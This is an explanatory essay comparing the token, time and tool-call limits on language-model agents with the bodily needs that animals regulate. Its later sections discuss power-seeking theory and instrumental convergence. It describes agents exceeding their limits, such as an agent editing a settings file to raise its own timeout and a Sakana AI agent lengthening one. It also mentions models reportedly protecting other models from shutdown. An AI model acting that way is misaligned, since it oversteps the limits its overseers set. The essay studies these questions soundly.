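# Token budgets, time limits and tool-call caps in agent training, compared with the needs that animals regulate

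## The limits placed on agents and the needs of animals

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task in many steps. A language model chooses each step, and ordinary software carries it out. People use agents to repair code, search the web and run experiments. Developers commonly limit how much text an agent can read and write, how many minutes it can run, or how many searches it can make. Some also train their models under these limits, or train them to use less text, less time or fewer searches.

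An animal's constraints come from its body, which has to keep its temperature, water and blood sugar within bounds. Much of what an animal learns to pursue helps keep them there. An agent's allowance of tokens, time or tool calls runs down as the agent acts, much as a body's stores do, and the task may fail if the allowance runs out too early. This similarity raises the questions of whether training under limits gives an agent something like a need, and what it would mean if an agent tried to get more than its allowance.

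### How an agent runs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units about the length of a short word or part of one. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so the software around it, called the harness, does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or a limit stops the run.

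Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short run in which a user asks the company's model, Claude, to fix the failing tests for one file. On the first turn the model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. On the second it reads the file and its tests. On the third it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth it writes a sentence to the user, which ends the loop. A developer can cap the number of turns that use tools, and a cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit. The software sets no cap by default, so an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

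During a run, the model can use only what it learned in training and this growing text. A limit can therefore affect its choices only if the text mentions the limit or gives some sign of it. Some limits are much more visible in the text than others.

### Tokens, time, tool calls and the context window

A token budget is the number of tokens an agent may use on a task before the harness stops it or the training procedure penalises it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an internal budget, because the model's own output uses it up, and distinguishes it from the external budgets of money, time and stock that an agent's actions commit. In the paper's formal definition, a run that exceeds its token cap is cut short and counts as a failure.

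A model does not always receive a count of its remaining budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that supplies one. Suppose a developer allows 100,000 tokens for a code security audit. The model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a first command, which brings the countdown to about 95,000. The command returns 2,800 tokens of output and the model writes another 4,000, leaving 88,200. After 1,200 more tokens of output and a final report of 6,000, the model stops with about 81,000 unused. The budget is advisory, so the model can exceed it, but the server cuts off any single response that exceeds a separate length limit. When the user sends a new message, the budget resets, minus the tokens of any earlier conversation still in the prompt.

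A timeout is a limit on how long a program or an agent's whole run can last before software stops it. Developers often set one timeout inside another. *VerlTool* (2025), a system for training models to use tools, allows 90 seconds for each interaction with the coding environment and 20 minutes for the whole attempt. A clock outside the model enforces these limits, and the model has no internal sense of time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 20 on a consumer's graphics card and 8 through a remote service, with nothing in the prompt to indicate which applies.

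An agent can find out the time by running a command that reads the computer's clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time, allowed this. It kept the official record of their running time outside their sealed environment, where they could not see or change it. In other set-ups, the model can influence the limit. Codex's tool for running commands, for example, lets the model set a timeout for each command, so a model that chooses a longer timeout is using a permission it has. A report that an agent extended its own time may be describing this kind of permitted change.

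A tool-call cap limits how many times an agent may use its tools. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a separate cap for each tool and ended the run when any one of them was exhausted. A web-searching agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not shown how many calls it had left, averaged 13.8 searches per question under a cap of 30 and 14.2 under a cap of 100. Raising the cap alone barely increased searching. Because the agent on average stayed well below both caps, these results don't show how it would behave when short of calls. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a project that trained models to repair software, the environment's reply at the end of every turn included the number of steps remaining.

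Unlike these limits, the context window is a property of the model. It is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the response it is about to write. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of a million tokens for most of the company's current models and 200,000 for the others. Every tool result lengthens the prompt, so a long run can fill the window. The server rejects a prompt that is too long and stops a response that reaches the limit. A harness can avoid both by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary, so that the work can continue.

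Only two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, automatically receive a running count of the space left in the context window. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Context windows* says the company trained Claude to use this count and to persist in a task to the end. Anthropic thus taught Claude to respond to a shrinking quantity by using the remaining space well, but the count gave Claude no way to increase that space.

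Testers set limits on agents to save time and money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, written for users of its testing software, explains that a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing, and that a command can hang forever. When a run hits a limit, the software scores whatever the agent has produced so far, nearly always as incorrect.

### Training by results

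Much agent training uses outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards an attempt at a task by its final result. An episode is one attempt, from the prompt to the reward. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode as the agent loop run inside a training environment, where the model repeatedly acts and the environment returns the result, until the model stops or uses up its allowance of turns or context.

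A model may be trained to fix a bug in published software. It gets the code and a description of the fault, reads files, tries changes and submits a repair, which the training software checks with a set of tests. In *SWE-Master*, the basic reward is 1 if the repaired code passes every test, both those that failed because of the bug and those that already passed, and 0 otherwise.

A single 1 or 0 says little about which choices were good, so a common method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts. For an attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the method computes a score called the advantage:

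advantage of *i* = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the rewards from that problem don't change the model.

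This calculation does not include the number of tokens. If one of the two successes took 10,000 tokens and the other 90,000, both have the same advantage. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) makes the general point that, under a pass-or-fail reward, training may reinforce any way of working that preserves the chance of success, even a wasteful one. Tokens have at most instrumental value here, meaning that they are valuable only because they help to get something else. For example, more tokens may allow another round of testing before the model submits its repair.

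Developers can reduce the reward for longer episodes, or withhold the reward when a limit cuts an episode short. Both adjustments favour ways of working that tend to finish in time, so the limit can shape the model's habits even if the prompt never includes a count of tokens, time or tool calls. The effect of reaching a limit on what the model learns depends on how developers score and use the interrupted episodes.

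### Homeostasis

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps its internal state within narrow bounds. A rat's core temperature, for example, is a regulated variable, a quantity that the body acts to keep within bounds. Its set point, the value the body steers toward, is near 37 °C. Nerve cells in the skin and brain act as the sensor. When they detect a drop in a cold room, the rat shivers, and it may also huddle or press a lever that it has learned will bring warmth. In a hot room it acts to lose heat, since a temperature above the set point is also an error, and in either case it dies if correction fails for long enough.

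Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, connect this kind of regulation with learning. In their theory, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points. They call the remaining distance "drive", and it explains why food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a fed one. In the same theory, warmth rewards the cold rat, so the rat learns to press the lever.

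Animals can also learn to counter a disturbance before it occurs. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, each after a distinctive signal. On the first day, their temperature dropped markedly. Over eight days the drop faded, because the animals learned to raise their temperature when the signal appeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned a new way to regulate their temperature, which they had needed to do since birth.

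### Two claims about budgets

These theories trace an animal's goals to needs that last its whole life. The idea might extend to agents. An agent uses up its token budget with every step, as an animal uses up its stored energy. When running out means losing the reward, training over many episodes might give the model a lasting concern for its budget, much as evolution gave animals hunger.

That line of thought mixes a claim about structure with a claim about motivation. The structural claim is that a budget is like a regulated variable. Judging it means looking for the parts that the rat has: a target value, with correction for a surplus as well as a shortage; something that senses the quantity; and some action that restores it. There is already some reason to doubt the claim, because the harness usually does the counting, the model may never receive the count, and a new task generally brings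 a new budget however the last one ended.

The motivational claim is that agents have come to want more budget. Evidence for it would be acquired resource-seeking, a tendency, produced by training, to gather a resource even where it no longer helps with the task. Getting more budget is only weak evidence of this tendency, since an agent may lengthen a timeout, as one built by the company Sakana AI did, simply because its experiment would not otherwise finish. Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept collecting time or tokens after its work was done, or that gave up an easy way of finishing in order to collect them.

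Regulating something and wanting it could occur separately. A thermostat has a set point, a sensor and a means of correction, but few people would say that it wants the room to be warm. A miser wants to keep accumulating money, although no organ regulates a bank balance.

The evidence includes formal theory, which bears on the structural claim, and training experiments, which show what habits a penalty or a cap produces. In controlled tests, researchers vary a budget shown to the model and record what changes. Measurements of deployed models and incident reports are closer to ordinary use, but they usually leave more doubt about why an agent acted as it did.

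## A formal comparison of bodily needs and budgets

A hungry animal and an agent with few tokens left would both gain from a refill. Two mathematical theories predict this, so the resemblance doesn't settle whether a budget works like a bodily need. In homeostatic theory, a refill is valuable because it brings the body closer to its set points, while in the theory of constrained decisions it is valuable because it raises the chance of finishing a task. The theories differ on what a decision-maker should do when it has a surplus, when the task is finished, and when it is offered a gamble.

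### Drive and reward

Keramati and Gutkin represent the state of an animal's body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. One coordinate might be blood sugar and another body temperature. The set points together mark the ideal location in this space, and drive measures how far the body is from it. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the gaps between each variable and its set point, then

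drive = (|*d*₁|ⁿ + |*d*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The numbers *n* and *m* control how steeply drive grows as the gaps widen. When an action changes the body, its reward is the drop in drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

With a single variable and *n* equal to twice *m*, drive is the square of the deficit. Suppose an animal's blood sugar is 40 units below its set point and it eats food that supplies 10. Drive drops from 1,600 to 900, so the reward is 700. At a deficit of 10, the same food lowers drive from 100 to 0, and the reward is 100. At the set point, the food pushes blood sugar 10 units too high, so drive rises from 0 to 100 and the reward is minus 100.

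A larger meal can therefore be worth less than a smaller one. At a deficit of 10 units, a meal of 10 units is worth 100, a meal of 15 is worth 75 and a meal of 20 is worth nothing. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing their theory by looking for this rise and fall, since in several earlier models the value of a meal increased linearly with its size.

Needs also compete. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, drive is again the squared deficit when only one variable is out of place, so an animal 10 units short of food gains 100 from a meal of 10 units. If the animal is also 20 units short of water, the same meal lowers drive from about 412 to 400, a gain of only about 12. This matches the observation that a strong need can suppress interest in other things, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

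Salt can change from unpleasant to attractive as the body's state changes. Rodents with normal sodium levels avoid strong salt solutions but drink them eagerly after a drug has made them lose sodium. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) simulated rats that regulated only sodium. They adjusted the simulation until it matched the preference of sodium-starved rats for sodium over potassium, so its success on that choice was built in. The simulation also reproduced changes in dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning about rewards, that they had not used for the fitting. The dopamine response to the taste of sodium grew with deprivation and shrank as the animal recovered.

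### How seeking reward keeps the body stable

An animal that pursues these rewards might still take a dangerous route to them. Keramati and Gutkin prove that it will not, provided that it discounts the future, meaning that it gives less weight to a reward the later it comes. A discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 expresses this. A reward one step away counts for γ times its size, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on. For any path that ends at the set point,

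total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

Every path starts with the same drive, so when γ is less than 1, the path with the most reward is the one with the least drive along the way.

Suppose drive starts at 100. One path goes directly to the set point and earns a reward of 100. A second path first moves away, raising drive to 400, and then returns to the set point, earning rewards of −300 and then 400. Without discounting, both paths earn a total of 100, although the second might kill the animal. With γ = 0.9, the later reward counts for 360, so the second path earns 60 and the direct path is better.

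The proof assumes that every path ends at the set point, but doesn't show that an animal can get there. It also assumes that the animal judges outcomes correctly. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell to estimate early what food will do for the body. Saccharin tastes nourishing but has no calories. An animal that relies on taste will treat saccharin as a reward, even though consuming it doesn't make the animal any more stable.

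### Acting ahead of need, and wanting without it

Psychologists had largely given up drive theories by the time this mathematical version appeared. One difficulty was that animals often act before they lack anything. Sterling (2018), in *Predictive regulation and human design*, calls regulation by prediction "allostasis". The brain combines information from the body and the surroundings, predicts what the body will need and prepares for it. Clocks in the body's tissues, for instance, activate the liver before meals and the muscles before exercise. Sterling argues that this is more efficient than homeostasis, which in his account corrects errors only after they occur.

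Researchers largely agree that animals anticipate their needs, but they dispute how far this overturns the older idea of homeostasis. According to *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* (2019), Sterling wanted allostasis to replace homeostasis, partly because the body's values don't stay constant. Critics replied that the founders of homeostatic theory already knew that these values vary.

Keramati and Gutkin keep the set point and explain anticipation as the result of learning. They simulated the alcohol experiment from the previous section, letting the animal choose at the signal between warming itself and doing nothing. The reward for each choice is the sum of the discounted changes in drive over the next 24 hours. These include the effect of the coming drop in temperature, so warming in advance gives a higher reward than doing nothing. This reply explains anticipation but doesn't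 cover set points that change with experience, which Keramati and Gutkin list as future work.

The other difficulty was that animals pursue things they don't need. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews the evidence. Rats generally don't eat more when they return to a place where they used to be hungry, but a signal that used to come with food while they were hungry can start them eating again when they are full. In another experiment, dogs that received their daily calories through a vein and could also eat as they wished kept eating their usual amount and became obese.

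Berridge explains such results by incentive salience, the pull that a reward or a signal for it has on an animal at a given moment, which is distinct from both pleasure and deliberate desire. Hunger mainly strengthens the pull of food, and has little effect on behaviour without food or a signal for it. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues express this with a factor, κ (kappa), that adjusts the learned value of a signal to the body's current state. The adjustment can be immediate. Berridge describes rats that had learned to avoid a lever because it signalled an intensely salty taste. When they lacked salt for the first time, the lever attracted them before they could learn that salt would now help.

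A homeostatic learner could manage the same reversal if it predicted the salty taste and worked out the reward from its current deficit, and Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that makes this kind of calculation. Duriez and colleagues go further and say that the framework accounts for both allostasis and incentive salience. For overeating, however, Keramati and Gutkin have to add something to the reward:

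reward = drop in drive + *T*

*T* is a bonus for especially tasty food. When drive is the squared deficit, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*), where *K* is the amount the food supplies. A bonus of 100 on a portion of 10 therefore acts like a 5-unit increase in the set point, and the simulated animal settles above its original set point.

This reproduces overeating, but *T* is a reward for something that meets no need. The dogs are also hard to fit, because in the model calories from a vein would bring the animal up to its set point, and further eating would then be punishing. The theory doesn't cover rewards with no known regulated variable, such as novelty and company, so homeostasis explains only part of what animals want. An agent that sought tokens it had no use for might still resemble an animal, but one driven by incentive salience rather than hunger.

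### A budget as a constraint

A decision-maker with a budget needs no set point. Its problem is to choose actions that

maximise expected task reward, while total cost ≤ *B*

where *B* is the budget. Spending now leaves less for later, so a good choice depends on the remaining budget, *b*, as well as on the state of the task, *s*. The value of being in a given position is

*V*(*s*, *b*) = the highest value, among the affordable actions, of [expected reward now + expected *V*(next state, *b* − cost of the action)]

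In this formula, the remaining budget only limits what the decision-maker can still do. No term rewards having a lot of budget or penalizes having too much.

Consider an agent trying to repair a program. Each attempt costs 1 unit of budget and succeeds with probability 0.3, whatever happened before. A repair earns a reward of 1, and failure earns nothing. The probability that *b* attempts all fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself *b* times, so

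*V*(*b*) = 1 − 0.7ᵇ

One more attempt raises this value by 0.3 × 0.7ᵇ.

| Attempts left | Probability of success | Gain from one more attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.008 |

Economists call the gain from one more unit of budget its shadow price. Here it is about 35 times higher with no attempts left than with ten. Scarcity makes a refill more valuable even though the agent has no drive. Both theories therefore predict that an agent will try harder to get more budget as it runs low, so this behaviour can't show which theory is right.

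If the agent would stop well short of its limit anyway, the shadow price is close to zero. That may be why a higher cap made little difference to the web-searching agent in the previous section.

The shadow price depends on the task as well as on how much budget is left. With one attempt left, another is worth 0.21 if each succeeds with probability 0.3, but only 0.09 if each succeeds with probability 0.9. Another attempt is worth nothing if the program can't be repaired or already works. An agent could instead have a drive equal to the square of its deficit from a set point of ten attempts. If it repaired the program with its last attempt, it would still be ten attempts short, and a refill of ten would earn it a reward of 100. An experimenter could therefore keep the remaining budget the same, change the task, and see whether the agent's interest in a refill changes.

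A plain budget can also produce behaviour that looks like a set point. Suppose the agent must request its attempts before it starts, and each one lowers its reward by 0.1. The fourth attempt adds about 0.103 to the probability of success and the fifth about 0.072, so the agent should request four. Someone who saw only its requests might conclude that it had a set point of four. But if it received ten attempts with no deduction, it would have no reason to get rid of six. If it could request attempts at any time, it would do best to use the ones it had before requesting another, since one of them might succeed.

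Models of animals contain the same ambiguity. *Fatness and fitness* (2016) calculates when an animal should look for food if searching exposes it to predators and resting brings it closer to starvation. The animal is most likely to survive if it searches whenever its energy reserves are below a threshold and rests otherwise. This threshold resembles a set point, although the model contains no preferred level of reserves. Setting it too low is more dangerous than setting it too high, because the risk of starvation rises faster than the risk from predators. In *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain* (2016), the best target is higher when food shortages are likely to last longer, because the animal needs larger reserves to survive them.

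Some physiologists make a related objection to set points in animals, which they regard as levels where opposing processes happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can also be described as having a set point and a drive, so the two descriptions are equivalent. An agent's stopping at a target is therefore weak evidence of a need. It would be much stronger evidence if the agent gave something up to get rid of a surplus, because a plain budget gives it no reason to do so.

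A developer can also replace the token cap with a length penalty, which reduces the reward for each token the model uses. If the penalty is the only constraint, a larger allowance doesn't help the model, because there is no cap to relax. A penalty for straying from a target length in either direction is closer to a set point, but it applies to the tokens the model uses, not the tokens it has left.

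### Why a short budget favours a gamble

A cutoff can also change which risks are worth taking. Suppose an agent has two ways to repair a program. The steady method always takes 5 steps. The variable method takes either 1 step or 9, with equal probability, so it also averages 5. With a budget of 5 to 8 steps, the steady method is better because it always finishes in time, while the variable method finishes half the time. With a budget of 1 to 4 steps, the agent should gamble on the variable method, which still finishes half the time, because the steady method never finishes. With 9 steps or more, both methods always finish and the choice doesn't matter.

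Ecologists apply the same reasoning to a small bird that must store enough energy by dusk to survive a winter night. Under the energy-budget rule, the bird should choose a steady food source if that will provide enough. Otherwise, its only chance is a variable source that might provide more than average. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, illustrate the rule with an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder with four seeds on every visit and one with either one seed or seven. The juncos preferred the steady feeder at 19 °C but the variable one at 1 °C, when staying alive takes more energy.

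Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the mathematics. The bird's reserves at dusk follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it survives if they are above a requirement *R*. Then

probability of survival = 1 − Φ((*R* − μ)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. More variability lowers the probability of survival when μ is above *R* and raises it when μ is below.

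Lim and colleagues add that the strength of this effect depends on how close the bird is to the threshold. With *R* = 1, σ = 0.33 and an average of 1.1, steady food guarantees survival and variable food gives a survival probability of about 0.62. That probability rises to 0.94 at an average of 1.5 and to almost 1 at 2.3. At an average of 0.9, steady food means certain death and variable food gives a survival probability of 0.38. Lim and colleagues conclude that natural selection favours a clear preference only near the threshold, so animals far from it might show no preference, or even the wrong one, without contradicting the rule.

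The experimental results are mixed. Kacelnik and Bateson found 19 experiments that varied the amount of food and also changed the animals' energy budgets. Preferences moved in the predicted direction in 14 of them, but only eight showed a full switch from avoiding variability to seeking it. They suspected that researchers had left other failures unpublished. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) found a partial shift in rats, which avoided variable food when the journey between feeding places was short and were indifferent to it when the journey was long.

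*Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* (Banerjee and Thaker, 2025) found that lizards' preference switched from a steady food source to a variable one when they were hungry. The study let 46 lizards choose between a dish that always held two mealworms and a dish that held either none or four. Over 28 trials, well-fed lizards chose the steady dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times. Lizards that had gone 48 hours without food before each day of trials chose the variable dish 10 times on average and the steady dish 7.5 times. But the study did not measure the lizards' energy reserves, so it isn't clear that the hungry ones were near a threshold for survival.

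Ants did the opposite of what the rule suggests. In *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (2021), De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues trained 64 ants from colonies that had gone four days without food, and 58 chose the steady source. The researchers attribute this to ants perceiving sugar on a roughly logarithmic scale, so that a weak solution disappoints them more than a strong one pleases them. When the researchers adjusted the concentrations so that both options were equal on average on that scale, the ants showed no clear preference. The rule is hard to test on ants because the colony pools its food, so one forager's bad luck doesn't starve the colony.

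Even a strong preference for variability may have nothing to do with scarcity. Kacelnik and Bateson report that when the delay before food varies, rather than the amount, animals almost always prefer the variable option. None of the experiments on delay showed convincingly that changing the animals' energy budget changed this preference. Similarly, a single risky choice by an agent is little evidence that scarcity caused it. A test would have to compare the same agent's choices with plenty of budget and with very little.

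The squared-deficit version of drive leads to a different prediction about gambles. An animal with this drive should always prefer a certain gain of 10 to an equal chance of gaining 0 or 20, however hungry it is. At a deficit of 40, the certain gain is worth 700, while the gamble is worth either 0 or 1,200, for an average of 600. At a deficit of 10, the certain gain is worth 100 and the gamble is worth 0. The gamble is worse by 100 at every deficit.

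If an agent began to gamble only when its budget ran short, that would be evidence for a hard cutoff rather than a squared-deficit drive. It would not rule out a need, since juncos and lizards have bodily needs and made the same switch. They also face a cutoff, starvation, which the squared-deficit formula does not include.

### Six questions to ask of an agent

The differences between the two structures suggest what to check when an agent appears to care about its budget.

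| Question | A bodily need | A plain budget |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent sense the quantity? | Yes, through nerves and hormones | Only if its input includes a count or some other sign |
| Can it replenish the quantity? | Yes, for example by eating | Only if the set-up allows it |
| Is there a set point? | Yes | No |
| Does too much hurt? | Yes | No, though extra units may be useless |
| Does the quantity carry over between episodes? | Reserves last from one meal or day to the next | Usually not |
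| Does running out end the agent or only the attempt? | The animal dies | Only the attempt ends |

Sensing matters in both structures, since the best policy for a constrained problem depends on *b*. An agent that senses a quantity it can't replenish could still ration it, but rationing alone would not be evidence that the agent has a set point or wants more.

Software can meet the first four conditions for a need if a designer builds them in. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained simulated four-legged animals to look for red and blue food. Each animal could sense its two nutrient levels, which both had a set point of zero. In the basic version, each level fell by 0.00015 per time step, and eating a ball of food raised the matching level by 0.1. The main reward was the drop in squared distance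 from the set points. The animal died if either level went outside the range from −1 to 1. Starting from the set point, it would starve after about 6,700 steps without food, and eating eleven balls of one colour in quick succession would also kill it. By changing how the simulated bodies processed nutrients, Yoshida and colleagues reproduced several long-term feeding patterns known from real animals.

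These animals nevertheless got new nutrient levels at the start of every episode, and when one died, only the episode ended and training continued with the same neural network. Since a quantity can work as a need within an episode even if it resets afterwards, the last two rows of the table don't show on their own whether something is a need. The existence of a set point and the effect of a surplus are more informative.

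The difference in the last row does affect how an agent can learn. An animal cannot learn from starving to death. Keramati and Gutkin tested whether their model could avoid extreme states without having experienced them. They started 100,000 simulated animals 30 units from the set point, with no knowledge of which actions were good. Over 1,500 trials, none went further than 61 units away, because each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment long before the danger became extreme. A language model in training can run out of budget thousands of times, and the training procedure can adjust it after every failure, so it may learn to avoid running out even if it receives no penalty before the budget is gone.

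The formal theory shows which behaviours can distinguish the two structures, but it can't show which structure a trained model has, because the formulas describe ideal solutions and training only approximates them. A model trained under an ordinary budget might learn to value a refill only when it helps with the task. It might instead learn a cruder rule, such as getting more budget whenever the count is low, and keep following it after the task is finished. Both rules could earn the same reward in training if the model never had the chance to collect budget it didn't need.

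## Four explanations of why an agent might seek more budget

Suppose an agent's experiment needs 90 minutes but a timeout will stop it after 60, so the agent edits the settings file to raise the limit to two hours. The edit alone isn't enough to tell why. The agent may have treated the timeout as one more bug, or worked out that a longer run would help. It may have copied what programmers do, or training may have given it a habit of getting more time whenever it can. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to change the situation and see whether the agent still tries to get more time.

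### What each explanation predicts

In a local fix, the agent sees the limit as an ordinary line of code or setting that it is free to change. When a program stops with a timeout error, the agent raises the time limit just as it would correct a wrong file name. If this explanation is right, the agent should leave alone any limit that hasn't got in its way, and a clear statement that the limit is deliberate should usually be enough to prevent the edit.

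In instrumental reasoning, the agent also connects its budget with its chance of success. It may act before it reaches the limit, and may ask the user for more time, edit a file or start a second process, depending on what works. Its interest in more budget should rise and fall with the budget's shadow price, and so disappear once the program works.

An agent might seek more budget because it imitates people. Language models first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, and that text includes students asking for extensions and programmers raising timeouts. If an agent is imitating them, it should be more likely to seek more budget when its situation resembles theirs. For example, the words "due tonight" might prompt a request for more time when "step 14 of 20" would not, even if the remaining budget is the same. According to Fortune (2026), a University of California team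 suggested that models that acted to protect other models from shutdown might also be following patterns in human data. The team also raised the possibility that the models had a general aversion to harming other agents.

In acquired resource-seeking, training has made the agent seek the resource for its own sake, perhaps because episodes with more time usually earned more reward. This tendency should grow stronger as training continues.

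| Test | Local fix | Instrumental reasoning | Imitation | Acquired resource-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Stops | Stops | Usually stops, as people do | Continues |
| Extra budget cannot help | Continues only if the limit still causes an error | Stops once the agent realises this | Continues if the situation resembles a deadline | Continues |
| Extra budget costs task reward | Stops if the cost is clear | Continues only while the gain exceeds the cost | Depends on what people do in similar situations | Continues at some cost |
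| The tasks are unrelated | Appears where a limit blocks the work | Appears wherever more budget helps | Appears where the wording suggests a deadline | Appears even where more budget is useless |

Each test can mislead. An agent that has finished a task may want more tokens to check its answer, so the tester should choose a task where the agent can confirm that it succeeded. Seeking more budget across unrelated tasks is weak evidence by itself, because extra time is useful in most of them. An agent that gives up too much for extra budget may have misjudged how much it would help.

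Agents do misjudge such things. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models failed programs and let them choose one of four options before a single revision: a planning step of up to 2,048 tokens, a specification of what the program should do, a report from running some tests, or no help. Three of the four leading models in this part of the study chose the test report in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

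The researchers had separately measured the value of each form of help by supplying every combination to the same failed programs. They scored each revision by the share of hidden tests it passed. On short programs, the specification raised the score by 0.06 to 0.14, while the test report added at most 0.03. The gain from planning fell from 0.131 to 0.007 as the models became more capable. The models that nearly always chose the test report would have done better by choosing at random.

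A request for a resource is therefore poor evidence that the resource helps. The models may have overestimated how informative the test results would be, or followed the common programming habit of running the tests first. They rarely chose the planning step, the option closest to a larger token budget, so their choices showed no general attraction to tokens.

### Why almost any task can use more budget

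Instrumental reasoning could lead agents with very different tasks to seek the same things. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, describes drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* explains that Omohundro's "drive" is a tendency that will be present unless something specifically counteracts it. Unlike a drive in homeostatic theory, it has no set point. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares give computing power as an example of a resource such an agent would have reason to acquire.

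The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In his version, certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes time among the resources that could serve almost any goal. An agent repairing software and one searching the web have different goals, but either might do better with another hour.

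A simple inequality supports part of this argument. Let Π₁ be the set of strategies open to an agent now, and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of them. If the old strategies still work as well and cost no more, then

best value achievable with Π₂ ≥ best value achievable with Π₁

An agent with ten attempts can always stop after five, so having ten can't lower the best result it could get. The extra attempts may not raise it either, as when the program already works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this as an inequality and adds that getting more budget in practice can take time, change the surroundings or provoke a response. An agent that spends five minutes finding a way to gain two has less time left than if it hadn't tried.

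### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general result about what an optimal policy would do if the same rewards were attached to different outcomes. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

Suppose an agent repairing a program has reached its time limit. It can stop, which leaves the program unrepaired, or get an extension and then choose between repair A and repair B. Only the final outcome earns a reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Stopping is optimal in the two cases where the unrepaired program has the highest reward, and getting the extension is optimal in the other four.

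The theorem defines the power of a state *s* as

power of *s* = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [value of the best policy from *s* − reward at *s*]

where γ is the discount factor and the average covers the possible reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward the agent already has, which doesn't depend on its later choices. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, when γ is close to 1, the power of a state is roughly the average reward of the best outcome the agent can still reach. That is about 2.67 after the extension and 2 after stopping.

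The general result concerns two actions that lead to separate sets of possible futures. If one set contains a copy of the other with some state labels swapped, the action leading to the larger set is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. A shutdown state usually offers only one future, staying shut down, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

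### Objections to the theorem and the thesis

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which training only approximates. If a model never found a way to extend its time limit during training, it may not look for one later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, acknowledges this gap and extends the theory to learned policies in a later chapter, so the objection applies more to the original theorem than to the later work.

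Thorstad (2026) raises a different problem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Counting reward arrangements doesn't establish how likely an agent is to have one of them. Thorstad points out that someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her didn't avoid the opposite values just by luck. In the example, most arrangements favour the extension, but a developer who wants the agent to stop on time doesn't choose rewards at random.

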